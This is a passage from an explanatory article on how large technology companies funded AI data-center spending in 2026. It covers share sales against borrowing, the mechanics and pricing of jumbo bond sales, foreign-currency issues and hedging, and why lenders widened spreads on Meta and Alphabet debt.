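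Debt has a tax advantage because US companies can generally deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profit. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that pays $6 of interest saves $1.26 in tax, so the interest costs it $4.74 after tax. The advantage is smaller for a company that is buying a lot of equipment. Since 2025, US tax law has again let companies deduct the full price of most new equipment in the year they start using it, which can leave little taxable profit for interest to reduce.

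Borrowing is also faster than selling shares. A well-known company can sell a bond in a day without changing who owns the business. A company making a very large share sale usually has to lower the price to attract enough buyers, and existing shareholders may take the sale as a sign that managers think the shares are expensive.

Even so, Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of shares in June 2026, including $10 billion to the investment group Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). In the first half of the year it raised more from shares than from bonds, which brought in a little over $50 billion according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). Rijo also counts $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, some of which may be proceeds from the June sale.

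A rough calculation suggests why selling shares was a reasonable choice for Alphabet. Gerut reports that the company's shares fell by more than 11% after its October results, wiping out more than $280 billion. Alphabet had been worth about $2.5 trillion before the fall, and $84.8 billion is about 3.4% of that. At its third-quarter pace, it makes about $162 billion of operating profit a year, or $128 billion after tax at 21%. The new shareholders' portion of that is about $4.4 billion a year. Borrowing $84.8 billion at 6% would have cost about $4 billion a year in interest after tax.

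The two costs are close at first, but only the cost of selling shares changes with profit. If Alphabet's profit doubles, the new shareholders' portion doubles to nearly $9 billion, while interest on a bond stays the same. If AI disappoints and profit halves, their portion halves too, and Alphabet doesn't have to repay them. Managers who are sure of growth should therefore prefer debt. Selling shares as well protects the company if the managers are wrong, and it reassures lenders because shareholders take losses before bondholders do.

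Alphabet now has to persuade investors to provide new money for AI, on terms that depend on the market that day. The independent analyst Luke Lango told clients in October that the company was paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash", although the company's cash also belongs to its shareholders.

That dependence is also a reason for a company to borrow before it has spent all its savings. Data centers take years to build, and a company that has ordered chips must pay for them even if investors have stopped buying bonds that month. A cash reserve covers those payments until the company can borrow again. Oracle is less able to wait, because it holds less cash than its larger competitors and already owed $125 billion in August.

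### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to the expectations cited by Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. The companies' own forecasts cover different twelve-month periods:

| Company | Forecast capital expenditure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Calendar 2026 |
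| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Calendar 2026 |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | Apparently the year to June 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion, including finance-lease payments | Calendar 2026 |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion | Year to May 2027 |

Amazon's total covers robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In 2025, the total was $128 billion.

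Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its forecast. If its operating cash stays near the third-quarter level, its deficit will be between $21 billion and $31 billion, at least twice the third quarter's.

Amazon's forecast, by contrast, implies that its spending will fall sharply in the last quarter of 2026. It spent $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September, so to finish the year at $220 billion it can spend only about $9 billion more in the last quarter than it did in the same quarter of 2025. Its average for 2025 was $32 billion a quarter. Even if it spent $40 billion in the final quarter of that year, the forecast leaves room for only about $50 billion this time, compared with $77.3 billion in the summer. Amazon seems more likely to exceed its forecast than to cut back that much, because it had already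 raised the forecast from $200 billion in July and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that it was still installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds.

Oracle also appears to be planning a slowdown. It spent $28.5 billion in its first quarter, and its full-year forecast leaves between $61.5 billion and $66.5 billion for the other three, or about $21 billion each. Holloway (2026) writes in *Oracle Q1 Results* that the forecast raises questions about financing. Oracle says others will carry part of the cost. It expects to spend no more than $70 billion of its own cash, 龙玥 (2026) reports in *甲骨文电话会*, and some customers pay in advance or bring their own chips. Oracle says the AI contracts it signed in the quarter, worth more than $30 billion, need no extra capital from it.

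Fewer figures are available for 2027. The forecasts for Microsoft and Oracle extend into the first half of that year, while those for Amazon and Meta stop in December 2026. Gerut writes that Alphabet's capital expenditure will reach $300 billion in 2027. This is probably an outside estimate, since Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in October that details for 2027 would come with the fourth-quarter results.

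If the estimate is right, Alphabet will need much more outside money. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was 13% higher than a year earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $203 billion, leaving Alphabet almost $100 billion short before it paid any dividends.

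## How Alphabet and Amazon sell very large bonds

The largest technology companies can borrow $25 billion in a single working day. They can move this fast because they keep a general registration on file with the SEC, which lets them begin selling bonds within hours of deciding to. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) counts only 21 corporate bond sales of that size or larger in history, which bankers call jumbo deals, and ten of them were in 2026.

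### The steps of a sale

Alphabet followed the usual course in its dollar bond sale of August 6, 2026, first appointing banks to run it. Advisor Perspectives' *Alphabet seeking $25 billion bond sale* (2026), a Bloomberg report, names six, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. The banks advise on timing, collect orders, then buy the bonds from the company and immediately resell them to investors. Amazon paid its banks $84.7 million for the dollar part of a sale in March, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). That was about 0.23% of the $37 billion it raised. JPMorgan coordinated that sale, with 26 other banks in smaller roles.

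Timing can matter a great deal. The day before Amazon's March sale, no company sold bonds in the US market because the war in the Middle East had raised oil prices by 30%. Markets steadied overnight in Asia and Europe, and Amazon announced its sale at about 7:30 a.m. New York time the next day.

The company next divides the bond into parts with different maturities, called tranches. Banks and money managers tend to want debt that matures in a few years, while life insurers and pension funds want long bonds because they owe payments decades from now. Tranches let the company reach all of these buyers in one sale and keep the whole debt from falling due at once. The table compares Alphabet's two bond sales in dollars in 2026. The February spreads come from MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026) and the August coupons from The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026).

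| Maturity | February: size ($ billion) | February: spread (basis points) | August: size ($ billion) | August: fixed coupon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | – | – | 2.0 | About 4.5% |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 27 | 2.5 | 4.625% |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 43 | 3.5 | 4.875% |
| 7 years | 3.0 | 53 | 2.5 | 5.2% |
| 10 years | 4.25 | 63 | 4.5 | 5.45% |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 75 | 3.0 | 6.25% |
| 30 years | 4.0 | 83 | 4.5 | 6.375% |
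| 40 years | 1.75 | 95 | 2.5 | 6.5% |

The August sale had ten tranches because Alphabet split both the two-year and the three-year debt into a fixed-rate bond and a floating-rate bond, whose interest follows short-term rates.

On the morning of the sale, the banks announce a first price for each tranche, known as initial price talk. They quote it as a spread over Treasuries because Treasury yields will move during the day. The first price for Alphabet's 40-year bond was 155 basis points over Treasuries. Investors then sent in orders, which the banks record in an order book. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*.

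Because investors had ordered far more bonds than were for sale, the banks could cut the spread on the 40-year bond by 25 basis points to 130, a step that traders call tightening. On $2.5 billion of debt, the cut saves Alphabet $6.25 million a year, or $250 million over the bond's life. The banks then fixed the final terms, including a 6.5% coupon, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5.2% plus the spread of 1.3 percentage points. They also decided how many bonds each investor would get. Alphabet issued the bonds two working days later, on August 10.

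Tightening is normal for highly rated borrowers, but it depends on demand. A week before Alphabet's sale, a firm linked to BlackRock sold $12.5 billion of bonds for a Meta data center in Texas. Early orders were weak, so the banks had to sell at the price they first proposed.

After the banks set the price, investors can trade the bonds with each other, and the first trades show whether the price was right. Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds on October 29. The next morning, Atkins reports, its five-, ten- and thirty-year bonds traded at spreads 2 to 3 basis points wider than at the sale, after Amazon and Intel published disappointing news. A buyer of the thirty-year bond loses about 0.4% when its spread widens by 3 basis points. That loss is small, but buyers generally expect a new bond to gain a little on its first day.

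### Why order books overstate demand

Investors who place orders in a bond sale can reduce or cancel them until the banks set the final terms. When a sale is popular, the banks, in consultation with the company, fill only part of most orders, which gives investors a reason to ask for more than they want. The banks try to judge how much each investor really wants and cut back orders that look inflated, but they can't know for certain.

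Suppose a fund wants $100 million of a bond but orders $400 million because it expects the banks to fill about a quarter of each order. If every fund does the same, investors who want $25 billion in total will order $100 billion, and a $25 billion sale will look four times oversubscribed even though demand only just covers it. Inflated orders also encourage further inflation, because funds that see orders arriving quickly expect smaller allocations and ask for more.

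Some orders are sincere but only at the first price. A fund may want the bond at a spread of 155 basis points but not at 130, so it drops out as the banks tighten the spread. During Alphabet's €9 billion bond sale in May, for example, Invezz's *Alphabet's euro bond offering sees strong demand despite AI debt concerns* (2026) reported orders of more than €25 billion. Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026) reported bids of a little over €18.3 billion by the time the banks had priced the bonds, a drop of more than a quarter.

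Amazon lost a smaller share of its orders when it sold its first sterling bonds on September 9. Orders were above £12 billion before pricing, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026), and ended at about £10.65 billion, according to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026).

The $115 billion of orders for Alphabet's August sale is a peak figure, so it includes orders that investors later withdrew. A generous first price probably also raised the peak. Peak figures are still useful for comparing similar sales. Alphabet's peak orders were 4.6 times the bonds on offer in August, slightly below the ratio of about 5.2 in February, when orders peaked at $103 billion for a $20 billion sale. Demand for Amazon's July sale was much weaker, with orders peaking at $62 billion for $25 billion of bonds, or 2.5 times the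 amount on offer, according to Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*.

The arranging banks can also be buyers. When Alphabet sold Hong Kong dollar bonds in November, early orders passed HK$24 billion, of which HK$12.78 billion came from the banks running the sale, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting. Other orders came to about HK$11 billion, against a planned sale of at least HK$8 billion. For the Singapore dollar bonds, the arranging banks ordered S$790 million of about S$2.5 billion, and other orders came to about S$1.7 billion, against a planned minimum of S$1.5 billion. Banks may well want such bonds for their own holdings, but they also have an interest in making the order book look full.

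### The new-issue concession

The new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond over the yield on the company's existing bonds, is a better sign of how hard the company had to work to find buyers. Investors need a reason to buy the new bond when they could buy an old one from another investor.

Suppose a company's existing ten-year bonds trade at 60 basis points over Treasuries and it sells $1 billion of new ones at 68. The extra 8 basis points, called the concession, cost the company $800,000 a year, or $8 million over ten years. If the new bonds then trade in line with the old ones within a day or two, their spread falls to 60, their price rises by about 0.6%, and the buyers gain about $6 million.

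The average concession in Alphabet's May euro sale was close to this example, at 8.8 basis points, up from 7.8 in its previous euro deal. Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at Muzinich, thought investors were being paid for the volume of new bonds and not necessarily for any weakness in Alphabet's finances.

Amazon's concession in July was more than twice as large. *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. Bank of America called the sale the weakest new issue by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025.

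Alphabet's August bonds were first offered at a premium of up to 40 basis points over its existing debt, before the banks tightened the pricing. That figure is often misread as the final premium. Bloomberg described the initial premium as more generous than usual for highly rated companies, and Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management attributed it to softer demand. If the 40-year bond was the one that started at 40 basis points, tightening by 25 left a concession of about 15, which would be smaller than Amazon's in July.

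In the week of Microsoft's October sale, one of its old bonds, due in 2057, traded at 74 basis points over Treasuries, while the new bond due in 2056 paid 95. The 21-basis-point gap is only a rough guide to the concession, because the old bond has a much lower coupon and trades well below its face value. But it suggests that by then even a borrower with the highest possible rating was paying a concession well above 8 basis points on long debt.

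Concessions can also understate the cost of borrowing. When investors hear that a company is about to sell $25 billion of bonds, they may mark down its existing bonds straight away, which makes the extra yield on the new bond look smaller by comparison. On the day of Amazon's July sale, spreads on hyperscalers' existing bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points. A concession of 20 basis points measured against the previous evening's prices would include any such widening, but one measured against noon prices would leave out whatever had happened by then.

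Bank of America complained that Amazon's unexpected sale made it harder to tell how many more AI bonds were coming. A month later, Alphabet told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. An investor who believes this can buy in August without worrying that Alphabet will sell another $25 billion in October and push the price down. Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds twice in 2026, in February and August, so under the plan any money it wanted in the autumn would have to come from somewhere else.

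### The autumn sales

Neither Alphabet nor Amazon appears to have sold a bond in October 2026. Companies usually avoid selling bonds in the weeks before they publish quarterly results, when they know more about their finances than buyers do. Alphabet published its results on October 28 and began its next sale on November 2, three working days later.

That sale was one of several between October 29 and November 5, when four companies, not including Amazon, borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion by Moltzen's count. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion and Oracle $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026), so the other $15 billion was presumably Meta's. Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026) reported on November 4 that Meta was also borrowing in euros. If the €15 billion includes Alphabet's €6 billion,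 Meta raised about €9 billion.

Alphabet and Amazon made these sales between September and early December:

| Sale | Priced | Size | Maturities | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, pounds | September 9 | £4.25 billion | 3, 6, 12 and 19 years | About £10.65 billion at the end |
| Alphabet, euros | Apparently November 2 | €6 billion | Seven tranches, 2 to 19 years | Over €17 billion |
| Alphabet, Hong Kong dollars | November 12 | HK$8 billion or more planned | 2, 5 and 10 years | Over HK$24 billion early in the day |
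| Alphabet, Singapore dollars | November 12 | S$1.5 billion or more planned | 2, 5, 10 and 30 years | Over S$2.5 billion early in the day |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars | November 19 | C$6 billion | Four tranches | – |
| Amazon, convertible notes | December 1 | $13 billion | January 2030 | – |

The banks first suggested spreads on the sterling bonds of about 70, 90, 105 and 110 basis points over British government bonds, from the shortest maturity to the longest, according to The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026). Final yields ran from about 5.2% to 6.7%. Amazon had expected to raise £1 billion from each of the four tranches and raised slightly more.

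Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026) reports €17 billion of orders for Alphabet's euro bonds, citing a memorandum by the lead banks. That is about 2.8 times the size of the sale, almost exactly the ratio during the day in May, before orders fell. To attract this demand, Alphabet had to pay clearly higher yields than in May, according to Eastmoney's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026).

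Unlike ordinary bonds, the notes Amazon sold in December can be exchanged for its shares. *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that buyers can exchange each $1,000 of notes for 2.9306 shares. The exchange becomes worthwhile if the share price passes about $341, 30% above its level on the day of the sale. Buyers accept interest of only 0.75% a year in return for the chance of that gain. Amazon expected to receive the money on December 4.

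Most of what Amazon saves through the low interest rate goes toward protecting existing shareholders, whose stakes would be diluted if the notes turned into shares. Amazon is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on a capped call, a contract with banks that offsets the dilution up to a certain share price. An ordinary three-year bond might have cost Amazon about 5% a year, judging by what Alphabet paid in August and Microsoft in October. Paying 0.75% instead saves about $550 million a year, or $1.7 billion by January 2030, and the capped call uses up about four fifths of that. The sale also brought in buyers who specialize in convertible debt, at a time when holders of ordinary AI bonds already had plenty.

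### Borrowing in other currencies

EconoTimes reported from Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company sold $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of notes in other currencies in the first nine months of 2026. The November euro and Canadian sales added about $10.9 billion. By late November, Alphabet had borrowed more in foreign currencies during the year than in US dollars, even before counting its Hong Kong and Singapore sales.

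Amazon had raised over $92 billion by early September. The sterling bonds added $5.8 billion and the convertible notes $13 billion, bringing the total to about $111 billion, mostly in dollars. Amazon sold its first euro bonds, worth €14.5 billion, in March, followed by Swiss franc bonds and then C$14 billion of bonds in June. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026) described the June sale as a record for a company in that market.

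Companies sell bonds in other currencies mainly to reach new buyers. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and a fund that has reached its limit for Alphabet will not buy more at any ordinary price. A pension fund in Toronto or an insurer in Singapore that invests mostly in its own currency may own no Alphabet debt. Karl Schamotta, a strategist at the payments company Corpay, said in May that the dollar market was becoming crowded, which gave companies an incentive to borrow elsewhere. In Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (2026), Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights said of Amazon's March deal that hyperscalers need every group of investors, in every currency and maturity.

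These markets are much smaller than the American one. According to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, Alphabet's A$5.5 billion sale in August was the largest corporate bond sale ever in Australia and drew record orders of about A$18 billion. Even Amazon's record sale in Canada raised only $10 billion. Sales like these can take the place of one or two dollar bond sales a year, but a company borrowing this much still needs the dollar market.

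Selling in several currencies at once also complicates the timetable. In February, Alphabet opened its sterling and Swiss franc sales first and added dollars when the New York business day began. In March, Amazon started with dollars because its banks thought that would do more to reassure nervous investors. By then it was too late to price the euro bonds the same day, so Amazon had to carry the risk of bad news overnight.

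For the Asian sales of November 12, the banks quoted yields instead of spreads over Treasuries. They lowered those yields by 20 to 30 basis points during the day. The final yields are from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

| Yield | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong dollars, first price | 4.60% | 5.00% | 5.50% | – |
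| Hong Kong dollars, final | 4.35% | 4.70% | 5.20% | – |
| Singapore dollars, first price | 2.75% | 3.25% | 3.65% | 4.00% |
| Singapore dollars, final | 2.50% | 3.00% | 3.40% | 3.80% |

Alphabet borrowed for ten years in two currencies on the same day, paying 5.20% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.40% in Singapore dollars. The gap came from the difference in local interest rates, not from lenders thinking Alphabet was more likely to default in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's rates stay close to American ones because its currency is tied to the US dollar, while Singapore's are lower.

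### What hedging costs

A rise in the foreign currency can cancel the savings from a low foreign interest rate. Alphabet pays for most of its chips and data centers in dollars. If it borrows €6 billion, converts the money to $6.7 billion, and the euro then rises by 10%, it owes the equivalent of $7.4 billion. The extra $670 million would cancel five years of savings from an interest rate two percentage points lower.

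A company can remove this risk with a cross-currency swap. Suppose it can borrow for ten years at 5.8% in dollars or 3.7% in euros, while the safest borrowers pay 5% in dollars and 3% in euros. The company borrows €1 billion and swaps the euros with a bank for $1.12 billion. Every year, the bank pays the company the 3.7% it owes its bondholders, and the company pays the bank interest in dollars. After ten years, the company and the bank return the original sums, whatever the euro is worth by then.

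The bank charges for the difference between the two currencies' interest rates, here 2 percentage points, plus a further amount that depends on supply and demand for such swaps. If that is 0.05 points, the company's cost in dollars is roughly

3.7% + (5% − 3%) + 0.05% = 5.75%

The apparent saving of 2.1 points has shrunk to 0.05 points, or about $560,000 a year. It remains because euro lenders asked for a smaller spread, 0.7 points rather than 0.8. If the bank's extra charge rises above 0.1 points, borrowing in euros costs more than borrowing in dollars. The charge can rise that far when many American companies sell euro bonds in the same weeks and all want to swap the money into dollars.

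Some companies can skip the swap. Alphabet has large sales in Europe, so it can pay interest on euro bonds with the euros it earns there. A stronger euro then raises the dollar value of both its euro debt and its euro income.

### The hundred-year bond

The most unusual of the foreign bonds was a sterling bond that Alphabet sold in February and does not have to repay for 100 years. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since the late 1990s. It was part of a £5.5 billion sale, according to *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's lawyers. gmt8press' *Alphabet's pound bond issuance received a record-breaking 24 billion pound subscription order* (2026) put orders for the whole sterling sale at £24 billion.

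Britain is a natural place to sell a 100-year bond, because its pension funds and life insurers owe payments far into the future and look for assets to match. At a yield of 6%, £100 due in a century is worth about 30 pence today, so almost all of the bond's value comes from its yearly coupons. A 100-year bond is also only a little more sensitive to interest rates than a 30-year one. If both have a 6% coupon and yields rise to 7%, the price of the 100-year bond falls from £100 to about £85.70 and the price of the 30-year bond falls to about £87.60.

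The larger difference is in credit risk. The buyer depends on Alphabet, founded as Google in 1998, to keep paying into the 2120s. Alphabet has fixed its interest cost for a century and never has to refinance the debt in a bad market.

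## Why lenders charge the strongest technology companies more

Alphabet paid 95 basis points over Treasuries on the 40-year dollar bonds it sold in February 2026, and 130 on those it sold in August. Wider spreads like these account for part of the rise in the strongest technology companies' borrowing costs in 2026, and higher Treasury yields account for the rest.

### The bond behind Meta's 7%

In early October, AFP wrote in an article carried by Hürriyet Daily News that even Meta had been forced to offer more than 7% a year. Meta had almost certainly not sold a bond of its own at that yield. Its previous investment-grade sale was in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The Technology Express reported that the longest bond in that sale, due in 2066, paid 147 basis points over Treasuries. It would have yielded 7% only if long-term Treasuries yielded more than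 5.5%, but they yielded only about 5.2% in August, after mostly rising for months.

The bond AFP described was most likely one sold on July 27 by Sopaipilla Investor, the company through which BlackRock's funds own 80% of a data center in El Paso, Texas, that Meta will rent. Sopaipilla borrowed $12.55 billion until 2048 at about 7.5%, or 275 basis points over the ten-year Treasury, according to 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*. A few days earlier, investors had been discussing a yield of "more than 7%", the wording AFP later used, according to 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*.

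On November 3, four weeks after AFP's article, Meta sold a 30-year bond in its own name at about this yield. 金融界 reports its spread as 2.2 percentage points. The 7.5% yield comes from an automatically written brief, DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), but the brief's lowest yield, 5.85%, matches the five-year coupon in Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale to fund AI* (2026). Each Treasury yield below is the bond's yield minus its spread, except in the second row, which uses the long-term yield from Alphabet's August sale ten days later.

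| Bond | Yield | Treasury yield | Spread | Treasury share of the yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, against the 10-year Treasury | 7.5% | 4.75% | 2.75 points | 63% |
| El Paso, against a long-term Treasury | 7.5% | About 5.2% | About 2.3 points | 69% |
| Meta, 30 years, November 3 | About 7.5% | About 5.3% | 2.2 points | 71% |

The El Paso bond runs for 22 years, but bankers priced it against the ten-year Treasury, presumably because Meta's rent repays the debt gradually. The spread shrinks to about 2.3 percentage points when measured against a Treasury with a maturity closer to 22 years.

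Only part of the 7.5% rate reflects Meta's own risk. Lenders to the El Paso project depend on 20 years of rent from Meta but have no direct claim on the buildings or equipment, and 赵 reports that S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta. In April, Meta paid just over 1.3 percentage points more than the US government on its own 30-year bonds. If that gap was still about the same in July, Meta's own risk accounted for less than a fifth of the 7.5%. About one more point compensated lenders for the project's structure and helped attract buyers in a weak week, and the rest was the US government's borrowing cost.

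### How the spreads moved

The table covers long-term dollar bonds, where the changes were largest. Spreads on new bonds include a concession to buyers, so they are somewhat higher than spreads on bonds already trading.

| Date | Company | Maturity | Spread (basis points) | New or traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Meta | 2054 | 94 | Traded |
| October 30, 2025 | Meta | 40 years | 110 | New |
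| February 2026 | Alphabet | 30 years | 83 | New |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | 40 years | 95 | New |
| April 30, 2026 | Meta | 30 years | Just over 130 | New |
| April 30, 2026 | Meta | 40 years | 147 | New |
| August 6, 2026 | Alphabet | 40 years | 130 | New |
| Late October 2026 | Microsoft | 2057 | 74 | Traded |
| October 29, 2026 | Microsoft | 30 years | 95 | New |
| November 3, 2026 | Meta | 30 years | 220 | New |

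Meta's spread on new 30-year debt rose by about two thirds between April and November. The increase is larger when measured from the autumn of 2025, but borrowing was unusually cheap then, so part of the rise since then only returned Meta to its 2024 spread. Meta sold its 2054 bond at a spread of 115 basis points in August 2024, according to PitchBook's *meta completes 30b bond deal amid ai investment surge*. The spread had fallen to about 74 by late September 2025, then widened by 20 in October, when Meta borrowed another $30 billion.

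Amazon's bonds are harder to track over the year, but in July it offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, which also suggests that lenders are charging strong technology companies more.

Spreads for companies outside AI changed far less than Alphabet's 35 basis points or Meta's nearly 90. The average spread on highly rated US corporate bonds touched 76 basis points in early December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Corporate-Bond Investors Party as Hangover Looms* (2025), and Reuters put the average at 78 in late October 2026. The two figures may come from different indexes, so the difference of two basis points means little.

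Reuters' average spread for AI-related bonds was 115 basis points. Alphabet and Microsoft have much stronger ratings than the average investment-grade company, so a group that includes them would normally pay less than the average. The AI group also contains many long-term bonds and weaker companies such as Oracle, both of which have higher spreads, and this explains some of the gap. A comparison with only AA-rated companies outside AI would be fairer and would probably show a larger gap.

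### Too many bonds from a few companies

One explanation is that a large supply of bonds can push up yields, because many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. Suppose that funds with $1 trillion between them may each put at most 2% of their money into any one company. Together they can hold $20 billion of its bonds. While the company owes $15 billion, these funds compete for whatever it sells. Once it owes $60 billion, other investors have to hold at least $40 billion, including some who didn't want the bonds at the old price. The yield has to rise until those investors are willing to buy, even if the company is as likely to repay as before.

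Funds without a formal limit behave similarly. A bondholder gains little when a borrower does very well but can lose most of the money if the borrower fails, so a manager who already owns a lot of Meta debt wants a higher yield to buy more.

The hyperscalers have tested these limits quickly. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures published in Chief Investment Officer. Meta executives have also told bankers and fund managers that the company may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, according to 李. Investors who expect that much new debt have a reason to wait for a better price.

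If the supply of bonds is raising spreads, a large sale by one AI company should widen spreads at the others. Bonds outside AI should be largely unaffected, and AI spreads should narrow when the companies borrow less. The first prediction held in July, when spreads on existing hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points on the day Amazon announced an unexpected $25 billion bond sale. Amazon's borrowing revealed very little about whether Microsoft or Alphabet could repay their debts, so the widening is consistent with supply being the cause.

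The El Paso sale provides a closer comparison. Nine months earlier, Meta had arranged a project in Louisiana called Hyperion, and an S&P analyst described the El Paso deal as almost a copy of it. Yet on the day of the El Paso sale, 李 reports, the Louisiana bonds traded at a spread about 50 basis points lower than the new bonds. A difference in Meta's ability to pay can't explain the gap, because both sets of bonds depend on rent from Meta. The projects differ in location and progress, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it was probably the extra yield needed to attract buyers for $12.55 billion of new debt at once.

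Investors' orders for Meta's own bonds support the supply explanation less clearly. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that orders peaked at about $125 billion for the $30 billion sale in October 2025 and $96 billion for the $25 billion sale in April. In November they peaked at $58 billion for $15 billion of bonds. Orders stayed at roughly four times the amount on offer because Meta paid more, which it would have had to do whether buyers had little room left for its bonds or had begun to doubt the company.

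### Doubts about repayment

The other explanation is credit risk. Meta, Amazon and Alphabet are spending more than their businesses bring in, they owe more than they did a year ago, and nobody knows how much their data centers will earn. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) adds that some AI companies invest in their own customers, who use the money to buy from them, and that this makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is.

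If credit risk is the cause, spreads should differ between companies according to their finances, and should react to results and spending plans. Rating agencies should also become more worried. They have, but so far mainly about Meta:

| Company | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Aa2, stable outlook | AA+, stable outlook |
| Meta | Aa3, stable outlook | AA-, negative outlook since October 30 |

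*Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) lists these ratings for early November. Moody's Aa3 is equivalent to S&P's AA-, and Alphabet is rated one step above that grade at Moody's and two steps above it at S&P. Microsoft has the highest rating, AAA, and Amazon is between AA- and AAA.

S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative at the end of October, which means it may lower the rating within about two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI. S&P expects Meta's capital expenditure to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

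According to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026), S&P has said it may cut Meta's rating if it expects leverage to stay above 1.0 and free cash flow to remain negative after 2028. Leverage here means debt relative to a year's earnings, after S&P's own adjustments. Meta's was about 0.1 in 2025 and could reach 1.1 in 2027 if AI brings in less than planned.

These worries are mild by the standards of corporate lending. Many junk-rated companies owe four or five times their yearly earnings, and a one-step cut would leave Meta at A+, still far above junk. Moody's was even less worried and expected Meta to keep more cash than debt, Reuters reported, even though Meta already owed $83.67 billion at the end of September. The agencies may disagree partly because of leases. Meta has promised $355.7 billion in future rent, and S&P warned that such commitments would weaken Meta's finances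 further.

A calculation shows how little of the wider spread can come from expected defaults alone. A lender's expected loss each year is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money it would lose:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost

If a company has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year and lenders would lose 60% of their money, the expected loss is 0.06%, or 6 basis points. For expected losses to explain the whole 90-basis-point rise in Meta's spread since April, its yearly chance of default would have had to rise by 1.5 percentage points. That increase alone would give Meta about a 36% chance of defaulting over 30 years, which is too high for its AA- rating, even with a negative outlook.

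Most of the increase must therefore compensate lenders for something other than expected losses. Some of it may come from the supply problem, but lenders also charge for uncertainty about the risk and for the likelihood that an AI failure would hurt many of their other investments at the same time. As a result, credit risk can widen a spread by much more than the expected loss.

### Meta and Alphabet in the same week

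The clearest test came in November, when Alphabet and Meta both sold euro bonds within two days. Alphabet had sold them several times before, but this was Meta's first sale. If European funds were mainly worried about holding too much of one company's debt, they should have charged Meta relatively little, because they had more room to buy its bonds.

Investors charged Meta more than Alphabet. Ehsan compared bonds of similar maturity and found that Meta's spreads over the standard euro benchmark were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. Meta paid a spread of 263 basis points on its bond due in 2044, against 185 on Alphabet's due in 2045. Meta still drew a record €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of bonds, so investors were clearly willing to buy its debt if the spread was high enough.

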